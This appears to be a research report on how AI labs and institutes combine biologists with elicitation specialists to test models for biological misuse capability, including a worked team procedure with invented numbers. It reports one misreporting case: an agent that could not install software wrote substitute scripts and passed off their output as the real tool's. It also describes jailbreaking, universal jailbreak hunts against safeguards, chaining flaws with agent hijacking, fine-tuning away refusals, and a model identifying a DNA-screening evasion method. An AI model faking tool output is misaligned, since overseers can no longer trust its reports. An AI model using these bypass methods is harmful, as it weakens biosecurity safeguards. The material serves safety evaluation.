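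Without a scientist to check the scores, elicitation specialists could mistake agreement between model graders for accuracy. In *Beyond SMILES* (Wijaya, 2026), a drug discovery study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 400 answers from four other models on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 3 (expert-level). A human expert scored 80 of them without knowing which model had written each one. The expert and Sonnet agreed poorly (kappa = 0.22), and Sonnet gave the higher score in 81% of their disagreements. When Claude Opus rescored 40 answers, it agreed with Sonnet much more closely (kappa = 0.78).

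Most disagreements were over whether an answer was correct or expert-level, so Claude wasn't generally mistaking nonsense for science. Wijaya also used only one expert, who may have been unusually strict. But the expert found that answers tended to be right in direction but overconfident about quantities, and a wrong quantity in a laboratory procedure can make the work fail.

*BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, suggests why agreement between graders can mislead. GPT-5.4-mini graded enough like an expert to stand in for one when people had written the exam answers, but not when models had, and red teams grade almost entirely model-written answers.

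*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 26 models with three trained examiners on 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. On the ten answers where the official grading rules determined the grade, all 29 graders gave similar scores. On the other five, one examiner read the answers differently from the other two. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority reading. The majority may well have been right, but if only one biologist notices a flaw, adding more model graders probably won't help.

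An answer key doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model graders often failed to follow a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping in different answers, so the study doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice. A biologist's key could cause a real conflict if it corrected a common misconception or relied on a result newer than the grader's training data.

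### Can models replace the expert judge?

Models now outscore many experts on written tests, which is a serious argument for trusting their judgement. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, and that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) calls the test a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. It also reports that models had nearly matched experts on two tests of laboratory protocols, scoring 78% to the experts' 79% on one and 34% to their 38% on the other.

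The experts judge individual statements better than their 22.1% score suggests. In the test's recommended format, each question has four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for judging all of them correctly. With six independent statements per question, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judges 87% correctly would score about 44%. o3 still did better than the experts, so a biologist who disagrees with a strong model won't always be right. But judging statements that virologists have already written is easier than finding the one bad assumption in three pages of a model's prose.

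Some studies also suggest that models can grade about as well as experts. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, the better model graders agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60 against 0.59). *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that agreement between model graders and people fell within the range of agreement among five experts on all three qualities it measured. In biology, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported preliminary evidence that an automated grader matched human experts, but called for a more rigorous study.

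In *PRBench* and the study by Persaud and colleagues, however, the graders worked from detailed rubrics listing what to look for. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up at RAND, suggests how much difference this makes. The study gave GPT-4.1 and three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory biology in college, the same 48 answers to biology questions and a rubric written by doctoral-level biologists. The assistants' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 18.7% of the scale, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4.1. After an adjustment for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

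Three assistants are too few to show that people who know little biology can grade as well as GPT-4.1. The answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small, older model whose mistakes may have been easier to spot than a current model's. But the result fits the idea that much of the expertise was in the rubric. In the PCR example, one line from a biologist, such as "must identify contamination", would have let the non-biologist find the right answer.

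Model graders also need good elicitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that these graders may be under-elicited. In Dev and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than the research assistants, with an average error of 26.3%, but its error fell to 15.5% when it checked one rubric item at a time. But when the researchers used software to optimise the grading prompt on synthetic examples, GPT-4o's error on the same biology answers rose from 13.1% to 28.3%, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. They suspected that the prompts had become too closely fitted to the synthetic examples, and recommended checking any automated grader against domain experts before using it.

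The grading evidence therefore supports using models to apply a scientist's criteria to thousands of answers, but it offers much weaker support for letting models choose the criteria. Open-ended red teaming depends heavily on that choice, because nobody can write a rubric for everything a model might say. SecureBio's experts, for instance, had to notice GPT-5.5's unsupported citation themselves during a conversation.

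## How have laboratories and institutes combined scientists with machine-learning staff?

Developers and outside testers have combined scientific and machine-learning expertise in at least five ways. The table shows who works with the model and who judges its answers in each arrangement. Many tests use more than one.

| Arrangement | Who works with the model | Who judges the answers |
|---|---|---|
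| Teaching scientists to elicit | Scientists | The same scientists |
| Pairing | Scientists and specialists together | Scientists, during the session |
| Working in sequence | Specialists, using tasks that scientists wrote | Scientists, or software that applies their scoring guide |
| Preparing a model first | Specialists, then scientists | Scientists |
| One person with both skills | That person | That person, ideally with a second scientist |

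### Teaching scientists to elicit

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing the company's model. The experts learned to talk to the model, get around its refusals and assess its answers. Anthropic gave them a secure interface without the monitoring it applies to public users.

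The experts and Anthropic's staff first decided what would count as dangerous. They considered which information mattered, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. Causing harm often takes many correct pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic reported that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, rarely in most of the areas studied but more often in others. It concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor do things they could not do with the internet alone. The effect was probably small, but Anthropic thought it could become a real danger within two to three years. Two years later, OpenAI began treating a model as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

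Anthropic published no scores because it considered the details too sensitive. It also didn't say how many experts shared the 150 hours. Five experts would have had about 30 hours each and fifteen would have had 10, and they spent part of that time learning. If the experts had repeated their earliest questions in the final month, Anthropic could have measured how much the practice helped. The experts also had to learn to get around refusals, which suggests that they spent some of their time on an obstacle Anthropic could have removed.

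Almost two years before OpenAI announced its pairs, Anthropic recommended that subject-matter experts and language-model experts together spend at least 100 hours with a model.

Disagreements between scientists are hard to interpret when each one both questions the model and judges its answers. Anthropic later reported that experts who tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached mixed conclusions, with some noticing greater knowledge of certain aspects of weaponization in its answers. The experts may have judged similar answers differently, or some may have been better at getting good answers. Having them grade each other's transcripts would help to distinguish between these explanations.

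### Pairs and mixed teams

OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it was pairing red teamers with biologists, but gave no team sizes, hours or results. A month later, it published a system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. In the card, OpenAI describes its biological testing in detail but mentions no such pairs. They may have worked on other tests, or OpenAI may have left them out of the card.

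UK AISI had the best-documented mixed team. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team combined AI red teaming with biosecurity expertise and began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025. It looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's protections across many dangerous questions.

OpenAI gave the team far more than an attacker would have:

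- prototypes of its safeguards and helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option of testing with some protections, including account bans, switched off.

OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses UK AISI found, and UK AISI then tested again. Their work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The ChatGPT agent card reports seven universal attacks found over four rounds, all of which OpenAI patched. Towards the end, finding such an attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

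The results are impressive, but they don't show how much the mix of skills contributed. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the team were scientists, who wrote the prompts or who decided whether an answer was harmful. Inside information probably helped a great deal. Some of the weaknesses were faults in product settings that let content through without triggering moderation, and finding those may not have required biology. A second team with the same access but no biologists would have shown what the biologists added.

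A cybersecurity test from the same summer is a clearer example of two skills depending on each other. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assembled a team with expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security. The team found two flaws in ChatGPT agent but at first thought them useless because other protections blocked their use. According to OpenAI, the team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. Conventional security experts working alone might have stopped when the flaws seemed useless.

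Similarly, in biology, an elicitation specialist might get an incomplete answer and move on, while a biologist sitting beside them would see that only one piece was missing and suggest the next question. If the biologist read the transcript a week later, the specialist might no longer have access to the model.

### Working in sequence

Scientists can write the questions and a scoring guide, specialists can run the model, and scientists or an automated grader can score the answers, so the two groups don't have to meet. UK AISI's written questions and SecureBio's benchmarks largely follow this pattern.

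OpenAI worked with biologists with doctorates to build TroubleshootingBench, a test of practical laboratory knowledge. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the biologists wrote up procedures that they had personally used and that were not available online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each introducing a mistake and describing its result. They submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after checking their quality.

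Twelve other scientists then answered one question per procedure. OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a reference point for judging models. With only twelve people, that score is close to the third-best, so one unusually strong or weak scientist could change it noticeably.

Most of the effort comes at the start. Once the questions exist, specialists can give them to every new model, as often as they like, without taking more of the scientists' time. In a letter to NIST, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), who work on biosecurity at SecureBio and MIT, identified scale as a main weakness of human red teaming, because people have to do both the testing and the scoring. They suggested using models for part of both tasks.

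The main weakness of working in sequence is that nobody with scientific knowledge can follow up on a surprising answer. Software problems can also pass unnoticed between the two groups. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product seemed to change. It had been carrying out long chains of searches and reasoning, but began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below those of the older o3 model. To a scientist who received only the answers, the model would have appeared to know less biology. SecureBio noticed the change, and OpenAI reported it in the system card.

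In another SecureBio task, the agent couldn't install protein-design software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's. A biologist could assess the resulting proteins but might never open the log, where a programmer could discover the substitution without knowing whether the proteins were any good.

OpenAI also recruits outsiders to work in sequence with its staff. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions. Applicants needed only one of these kinds of experience, because OpenAI supplied the questions. In its job notice for a biosafety red teaming specialist, OpenAI gives the scientific work to that person, who would manage the bounty's questions and lead the final review of biological risk before OpenAI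 pays an award.

### Preparing a model for scientists to question

Specialists can also do their work before the scientists arrive. The usual way is to give scientists a helpful-only model.

OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. OpenAI reports that the agent performed about as well as an expert on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, but less well when it had to act, such as by operating biological design software. OpenAI suggested that incomplete responses and technical glitches might explain the difference.

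An elicitation specialist could have investigated those glitches during the session, but OpenAI doesn't mention one taking part. Unlike a specialist, the scientists were able to recognise that some of the agent's errors could set back a person with some experience by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

Without a helpful-only model, refusals can limit a test most in the areas its scientists know best. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it struggled to determine the full extent of the model's knowledge because the model tended to refuse questions in the virology specialties of two of the three experts. Describing a request as benign sometimes weakened the refusals, but the team did not focus on jailbreaking.

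About two months later, SecureBio's scientists could question a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much results can depend on the version tested. On a task that involved evading the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders, the version intended for release refused outright, while the helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. The helpful-only version reliably identified a known method of getting past one commercial screening system, though SecureBio thought an attacker would find the method inconvenient in practice.

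OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, while SecureBio kept control of its own methods. Such advice is an inexpensive way to share elicitation skill with scientists. But the developer has a stake in the result, and outside testers can't easily tell whether it has shared its best techniques.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and retrain. Testing only the released version would therefore have shown little about what a determined attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fine-tune the most dangerous version they could, in both biology and cybersecurity.

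They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and trained it on relevant tasks with a web browser. Scientists had helped create some of the training data and tests and supplied the human scores for comparison.

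The retrained model refused almost nothing, and its biology scores rose substantially. It still scored slightly below o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests and below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four SecureBio tests, it averaged about the same as o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

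Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Specialised training data may add little, but they warn that their dataset was small and incomplete, and that good data requires careful selection by domain experts. A shortage of scientists may therefore have limited even this very technical form of elicitation. The biology results also come from fixed tests, most of them harmless stand-ins for important steps. A biologist questioning the retrained model freely might have found abilities that the tests didn't cover.

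OpenAI had outside specialists check the elicitation. METR (2025) read a draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts from a similar experiment on another model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR counts eight as implemented, including five of the seven on elicitation, and a ninth as partly addressed.

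Two of the recommendations show what an elicitation specialist can notice without being a biologist. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the fourth, on protocol errors, mattered most. It asked OpenAI to train the model on material closer to that test, and OpenAI added protocols with deliberate mistakes. METR also asked which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. OpenAI published separate results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which makes the two causes easier to tell apart.

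For the review, OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review METR's public account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions did not change. It remained dissatisfied that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

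### One person with both skills

The simplest solution is to find people with both scientific and elicitation skills. OpenAI found 16 for its safeguard test of ChatGPT agent. All had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had worked on earlier biosafety red teams for the company. Their background suggests that many began as scientists and learned elicitation over several projects, so training scientists may be the main way to produce people with both skills.

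The red teamers tried to get the agent to give harmful help that matched a scoring guide, and submitted 110 attempts they believed were unsafe. They flagged another 69 as safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. After scoring guided by a subject-matter expert, 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. If all 16 came from the 110, only about one in seven of the submissions they considered unsafe exceeded the thresholds.

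An answer can be unsafe without reaching the threshold, so this doesn't mean the red teamers judged badly. But it shows why a person with both skills still needs someone else to assess the answers. Someone who has spent hours getting an answer may overrate it, and nobody else is in the session to disagree.

One clear advantage of people with both skills is that they can use their scientific knowledge in the next prompt without explaining it to a colleague. One biosecurity red teamer has claimed that models give their most dangerous answers in open conversation with somebody who knows both prompting and weapons and doesn't pretend to know less. This is one person's impression, without published measurements, but it is plausible.

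Holding back expertise matters less when the question is what a novice could get from a model, because the tester then has a good reason to pretend to know less. Holding nothing back is a better way to find the most that a model can do for anybody. For a similar reason, Esvelt and colleagues recommended recruiting red teamers with a wide range of skill.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people have both scientific and machine-learning skills. OpenAI's job notice lists AI evaluation experience as optional, which may be because few people have both skills or because OpenAI doesn't need both in one employee. OpenAI asks for enough technical fluency to work with its data and engineering teams, so it apparently expects to combine the skills across several people.

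### Hours and money

In the same notice, OpenAI offers a salary of $158,400 to $320,000 a year, or about $76 to $154 an hour for a full-time employee, which gives a rough idea of what a scientist's time costs. At those rates, the 150 hours in Anthropic's project would cost about $11,000 to $23,000. Outside experts with decades of experience may charge much more, and salary leaves out overheads. Even so, Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, more than 40 times the higher figure.

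Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to adding a scientist or a specialist to a team. Timing may be a bigger one. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only eight days. A pair would have needed two qualified people to be free during that period, while scientists can write questions months in advance.

The published hours also suggest that developers put much more human effort into safeguard tests than into open-ended capability tests. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours across three safeguard campaigns in 2025. According to published figures, scientists spent between 31 and 45 hours questioning a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. Those figures leave out several SecureBio staff and another group of experts, whose hours OpenAI doesn't give, and the 5,000 hours may cover more than one product.

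It makes sense to spend some extra time on safeguard tests, because they have to search for rare failures, while a capability test can stop as soon as the model shows a dangerous ability. But if the model doesn't show one, a few dozen hours of capability testing is weak evidence that it has none.

### What developers disclose about who did the eliciting

OpenAI describes its elicitation methods in two system cards, but neither passage identifies who did the work or whether biologists helped. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI lists further training (for example, to make a helpful-only model), scaffolds and prompting among its methods. In the equivalent passage of its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, it lists only scaffolds and prompting. In both passages, OpenAI warns that the results are a lower bound and that better elicitation might reveal more.

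The missing reference to further training doesn't prove that OpenAI had stopped using it. But on one biology test, GPT-5.5 and related models sometimes refused or gave deliberately limited answers, so OpenAI also reported the score they would get if every such response counted as correct. That score is a useful upper limit, but it can't show what the models would have written if they had answered fully.

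The lack of detail matters most when scientists find nothing alarming. Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a national security company, tested whether a version of ChatGPT agent without the final safeguards could help design new biological threats. OpenAI reports that they found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. It doesn't say how many experts took part, how long they spent or whether an elicitation specialist helped them, so they may have under-elicited the model.

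Sometimes no person writes the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of jailbreak tests, some about biology, that other models generated.

No published study appears to compare any of these five arrangements on the same model. OpenAI's novice test of ChatGPT agent had some of what a related comparison would need. OpenAI first recruited experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety, then contractors from scientific and technical fields other than biology. Both groups answered written questions about dangerous biological agents, with and without the model. Participants averaged 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. But OpenAI didn't report these averages separately for each group, so readers can't tell whether the model helped the experienced red teamers more than the contractors.

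## How should a paired team work, and what do official codes ask of it?

Two government-backed documents and one reporting standard cover most of the steps for a paired team, but no official document sets out a full procedure.

Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Every signatory has to assess four risks, one of which covers chemical and biological weapons.

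The US counterpart has less force. It is voluntary guidance from NIST, which published the second draft for comment in January 2025. The draft's standing is uncertain because it cites an executive order that President Trump revoked the same month, so it is safest to read it as technical advice, not US policy.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by researchers at METR, SecureBio and other organisations, lists 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about a benchmark. The researchers warn that meeting the criteria isn't enough for red teaming, and that a report could meet them even if the test was badly flawed.

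An example with invented numbers shows how the steps could fit together. Suppose a developer asks four biologists and two elicitation specialists to test a new model on 40 tasks.

### Agree on the threat

Before writing any tasks, the team decides which attacker it will simulate. NIST gives three examples of non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It suggests assessing an attacker's ability to use AI models separately from their scientific skill. The ability to use AI models includes building tools for the model, fine-tuning it on private data and getting around its safeguards.

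A paired team should write down how skilled it assumes an attacker is, both in the science and in using models. In the example, the developer worries about a trained biologist who is also good with models.

Companies that sign the EU Code promise to at least match the elicitation ability of the attackers in their risk scenarios. They also promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation, so they can't justify a weaker effort by assuming that attackers have little skill.

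The team also decides in advance what the results would mean. To meet STREAM in full, a developer has to publish the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and disclose whether it chose them before the test. In one of the standard's examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test. If a model scored lower, that would be strong evidence that it lacked expert-level troubleshooting skill, but a higher score would be only minor evidence that it had the skill. An easy test is therefore more useful for ruling an ability out than for ruling it in, and even ruling it out depends on good elicitation.

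### Choose the people

The EU Code requires evaluation teams to "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge". This is the closest any of the three documents comes to requiring a paired team. But a company could comply by having biologists write questions and engineers run them, without the two groups meeting. The passage also doesn't mention skill at elicitation, so a machine-learning researcher with no practice at it could count as the team's technical expertise.

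Industry objected to detailed staff credentials in an earlier draft of the Code. In the final version, the qualifications are only "indicative", and any one of them may be enough:

- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- a published evaluation method that the person helped to design
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or the equivalent if the field is new.

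The flexibility makes sense, because a doctorate is weak evidence that someone can get a good answer from a model, and strict rules might exclude some of the best elicitation specialists. But it also gives companies a lot of freedom to decide who qualifies. A short practical test would probably be more informative than any of these credentials. A specialist could try to fix a few known failures, and a scientist could grade some answers with hidden mistakes.

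The EU Code has a firmer rule for outside evaluators, who must have significant expertise in the risk and be skilled and experienced at testing models. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology called for independent domain experts. NIST's draft lists domain expertise and independence from the developer as factors to consider when choosing a red team. It also advises against incentives that conflict with the team's goal, and testers who depend on the developer for future work could have such incentives.

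### Write the tasks and scoring guides

Two of the biologists write the 40 tasks, all harmless stand-ins for steps an attacker would have to take. NIST's advice on safeguard tests is to make stand-ins at least as easy as what they replace. The same reasoning applies to capability tests, because a model could fail a stand-in that is harder than the real step and still be able to help an attacker.

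The specialists check each task for technical faults, such as a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The other two biologists independently check the scoring guide. STREAM gives a similar arrangement as an example of good practice, in which the team discards five questions because the experts disagreed about them.

An overly strict grading guide can make a model seem less capable than it is, for example by marking a correct quantity wrong because it is in different units, while a loose one can give credit for lucky guesses. For each task, the biologists should therefore list what an answer must contain, which mistakes would make the work fail, and which differences don't matter.

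They also write ten extra tasks and set them aside for later, because the specialists are about to tune their methods on the other 40.

### Train and brief both sides

It might be reasonable to start with each group training the other for half a day. The biologists would practise supplying context, rephrasing requests and recognising partial refusals, while the elicitation specialists would study answers that look good but would fail in a laboratory. The Center for Democracy and Technology proposes teaching red teams about common weaknesses in safeguards, which would help more in a safeguard test than in a capability test with a helpful-only model.

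Training the biologists will probably shrink the gap that the team is about to measure. To check, the team could adapt NIST's advice on uplift studies, which is to give participants time to learn prompting and to measure their starting skill with a short test instead of relying on self-reports. Each biologist could try three practice tasks before the training and three similar ones afterwards. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but they might reveal a large change.

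The wording of the team's instructions can matter too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker with 45 versions of a red team's instructions while keeping the attack method the same. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. No people took part, and the instructions with examples also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that examples would help a human team.

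It is safer to give everyone the same written briefing, keep it unchanged throughout and publish it with the results. If the specialists received a better briefing than the biologists, some of their apparent advantage could come from the briefing. Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the instructions if publishing the exact words would be risky.

### Let the scientists go first

Each of the two biologists who wrote the tasks now takes the other's 20 and questions the model without help from the specialists. They get passing answers to 12 of the 40 tasks and record the other 28 as failures.

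Starting with an unaided pass could take longer than working in pairs throughout, but it lets the team measure the elicitation gap for its own tasks, model and scientists. Published figures for physicians or novices cannot provide that measurement.

The unaided score also gives a rough estimate of what a trained biologist with little elicitation skill could get from the model. The biologists have to go first, because once they have watched a specialist get a failing task to work, they can't go back to working as they did before.

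For a fair comparison, everyone needs the same version of the model and the same basic tools. If the biologists had the public version and the specialists had a helpful-only one, the difference in their results would partly reflect access. The specialists can still use a scaffold they build themselves, because building it is part of their skill.

Signatories to the EU Code must give their teams adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. That version isn't always the most capable. STREAM cites an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed refusals also made the model somewhat less capable. So the team should try at least a few tasks on both versions.

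### Re-run the failures

Each specialist now works with one of the two biologists on half of the 28 failures. They read the failed transcript together, then change the prompt, add a tool or break the task into parts. In each round, they try a new approach to every remaining failure. By the end, the pairs believe they have good answers to nine more tasks.

The biologist can explain what went wrong and supply facts that the first prompt left out, but mustn't give away the answer. If the prompt contains the crucial idea, a good response shows the biologist's ability rather than the model's. Each pair should record every hint so that someone else can later discard any pass that depended on one.

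Some of the nine tasks might have passed on a second attempt without any new skill. To check, the team reruns the biologists' original prompts unchanged, as many times as the pairs tried new ones. This takes some computing time but very little staff time.

This work takes resources that a company might be reluctant to provide. Under the EU Code, evaluation teams should have enough computing power to repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. NIST suggests that if a red team has less expertise or time than the attacker, the developer can compensate by giving the team more access or dividing a complex task into smaller ones.

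### Classify what still fails

The pairs have 19 failures left. They assign each one to one of three categories.

| Category | What the transcripts show | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model or a filter held back some or all of the answer | 5 |
| Poor elicitation | The pair can name a likely cause, such as a crashing tool, but hasn't fixed it | 4 |
| Inability | The model had what it needed but kept making scientific mistakes across several approaches | 10 |

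When a specialist and a biologist can't agree on how to categorize a model's failure, they should label it poor elicitation. If that label is wrong, the result is mostly extra work, whereas mistaking poor elicitation for inability creates false reassurance. This fits NIST's advice to lean towards caution when results conflict and to avoid wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

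### Score blind

The two biologists who haven't queried the model now grade the best answer to each task. They see the answers in random order, without knowing who obtained them or whether a pair thought they were correct. This blinding matters most for the rescued tasks, which the pairs have put the most effort into.

The graders confirm the first 12 passes and reject three of the nine new ones. None of the other 19 answers passes.

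| Stage | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' unaided pass | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| After re-running the failures | 21 | 19 | 52.5% |
| After blind scoring | 18 | 22 | 45% |

The measured gap is therefore six tasks, or 15 percentage points. The biologists working alone found two-thirds of what the full team confirmed. Without the blind graders, the team would have reported a gap of 22.5 points.

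If the biologists' original prompts, repeated unchanged, also rescued two of the six tasks, persistence alone could explain those two, and only the other four would be evidence of elicitation skill. The estimate is also rough because there were only 28 failures. With six rescued, the true rescue rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

Suppose the three rejected answers contain scientific errors that persisted across several approaches. The team then has 13 cases of inability and nine unresolved tasks, made up of five refusals and four cases of poor elicitation. Counting the unresolved tasks as passes would raise the score from 45% to 67.5%, or 27 out of 40. The team should publish both figures. The higher one isn't a strict upper limit, because the team may have misclassified some of the 13.

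Companies that sign the EU Code have to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties, but the Code gives no figure. Basing the figure on the 15-point gap and the nine unresolved tasks would be better than guessing. NIST recommends considering a wider margin when a risk is more severe or less certain.

Last, the team runs its final prompts and scaffold, unchanged, on the ten tasks it set aside. A much lower pass rate would suggest that the rescued answers depended on help tailored to each task. The methods might then work less well for someone who simply copied them, but that wouldn't make the 45% wrong, since a skilled attacker could also tailor their prompts.

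To meet STREAM in full, a developer has to report how many people graded each answer, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements. STREAM also warns that a majority vote can suppress a legitimate objection, while letting one person decide gives that person a lot of influence. If there are only two graders, they could discuss each disagreement, and the team could publish how many they couldn't resolve.

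### Stop by a rule and record the effort

The team should choose its stopping rule before the first re-run. Otherwise, people can stop early if they hope for a low score or keep going if they hope for a high one. In the example, the pairs agree to stop after two consecutive rounds that each add fewer than two apparent passes, or after 15 working days, whichever comes first. Their rounds add six, two, one and then none, so they stop after the fourth.

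A stopping rule based on passes is simple, but it can end the work while obvious problems remain, as in the four cases of poor elicitation. METR's rule, which depends on whether evaluators have dealt with the major kinds of failure, would probably have kept the pairs working. If the team stops anyway, it shouldn't claim to have fully elicited the model.

The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, including design, debugging and analysis. SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5. Testers can prepare tasks before they get access to a model, but they can't re-run failures until they have it. A short access period therefore leaves little time for re-running failures, which is the work that most needs a pair.

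The team should record hours by role and by step, so readers can see how much effort the extra passes took. NIST recommends documenting a red team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. STREAM covers technical details, such as the exact model version, active safeguards, prompting methods, tools and compute limits. A developer can leave out dangerous details if it shares them with an independent party that vouches for the work.

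Signatories to the EU Code have to send the EU's AI Office a description of their elicitation and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents a developer from picking its best work. An elicitation specialist reading the samples could notice a weak prompt, and a biologist could notice a wrong grade.

None of the three documents requires an unaided pass. A developer that ran one could report it under STREAM's criterion on alternative testing conditions, which covers results obtained with different tools or safeguards. STREAM, published in 2025, says that model reports often left out basic details of method, so a developer that ran an unaided pass might not report it.

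Reporting hours by role could also show that a team is lopsided. In one of STREAM's invented examples of good reporting, six researchers work full-time on elicitation for eight weeks, about 1,900 hours in total, while outside domain experts spend 40 hours checking their approach. The experts might spend many more hours writing questions and grading answers. But if 40 hours were their whole contribution, a reader would have good reason to doubt that anyone had examined the model's answers closely.

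## How does the choice of team change the conclusion about risk?

Two teams can test the same model and lead its developer to different conclusions about its risk, and sometimes to different decisions about safeguards. An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be.

### From a test result to a probability

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a particular dangerous ability. The developer can ask scientists, elicitation specialists or a paired team to look for that ability, and each team will answer yes or no.

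| Team | Misses the ability when it is present | Reports the ability when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists alone | 60% | 5% |
| Specialists alone | 20% | 30% |
| Paired team | 20% | 5% |

Domain scientists often miss a model's ability to assist misuse because they don't draw out its full capabilities. Elicitation specialists accept convincing answers that are wrong, so they raise more false alarms.

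In a group of 1,000 models like this one, of which 300 have the ability, the scientists would miss it in 180 and correctly clear 665 of the 700 that lack it. They would therefore answer no for 845 models, and 180 of those, or 21%, would have the ability. The pair would miss only 60 and clear the same 665, so they would answer no for 725 models, of which 60, or 8%, would have the ability.

The specialists would correctly report the ability in 240 models and wrongly report it in 210, so their positive findings would be right 53% of the time. The pair would also correctly report it in 240 models but wrongly report it in only 35, so its positive findings would be right 87% of the time.

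| Team | Chance that the ability is present after a no | Chance after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists alone | 21% | 77% |
| Specialists alone | 11% | 53% |
| Paired team | 8% | 87% |

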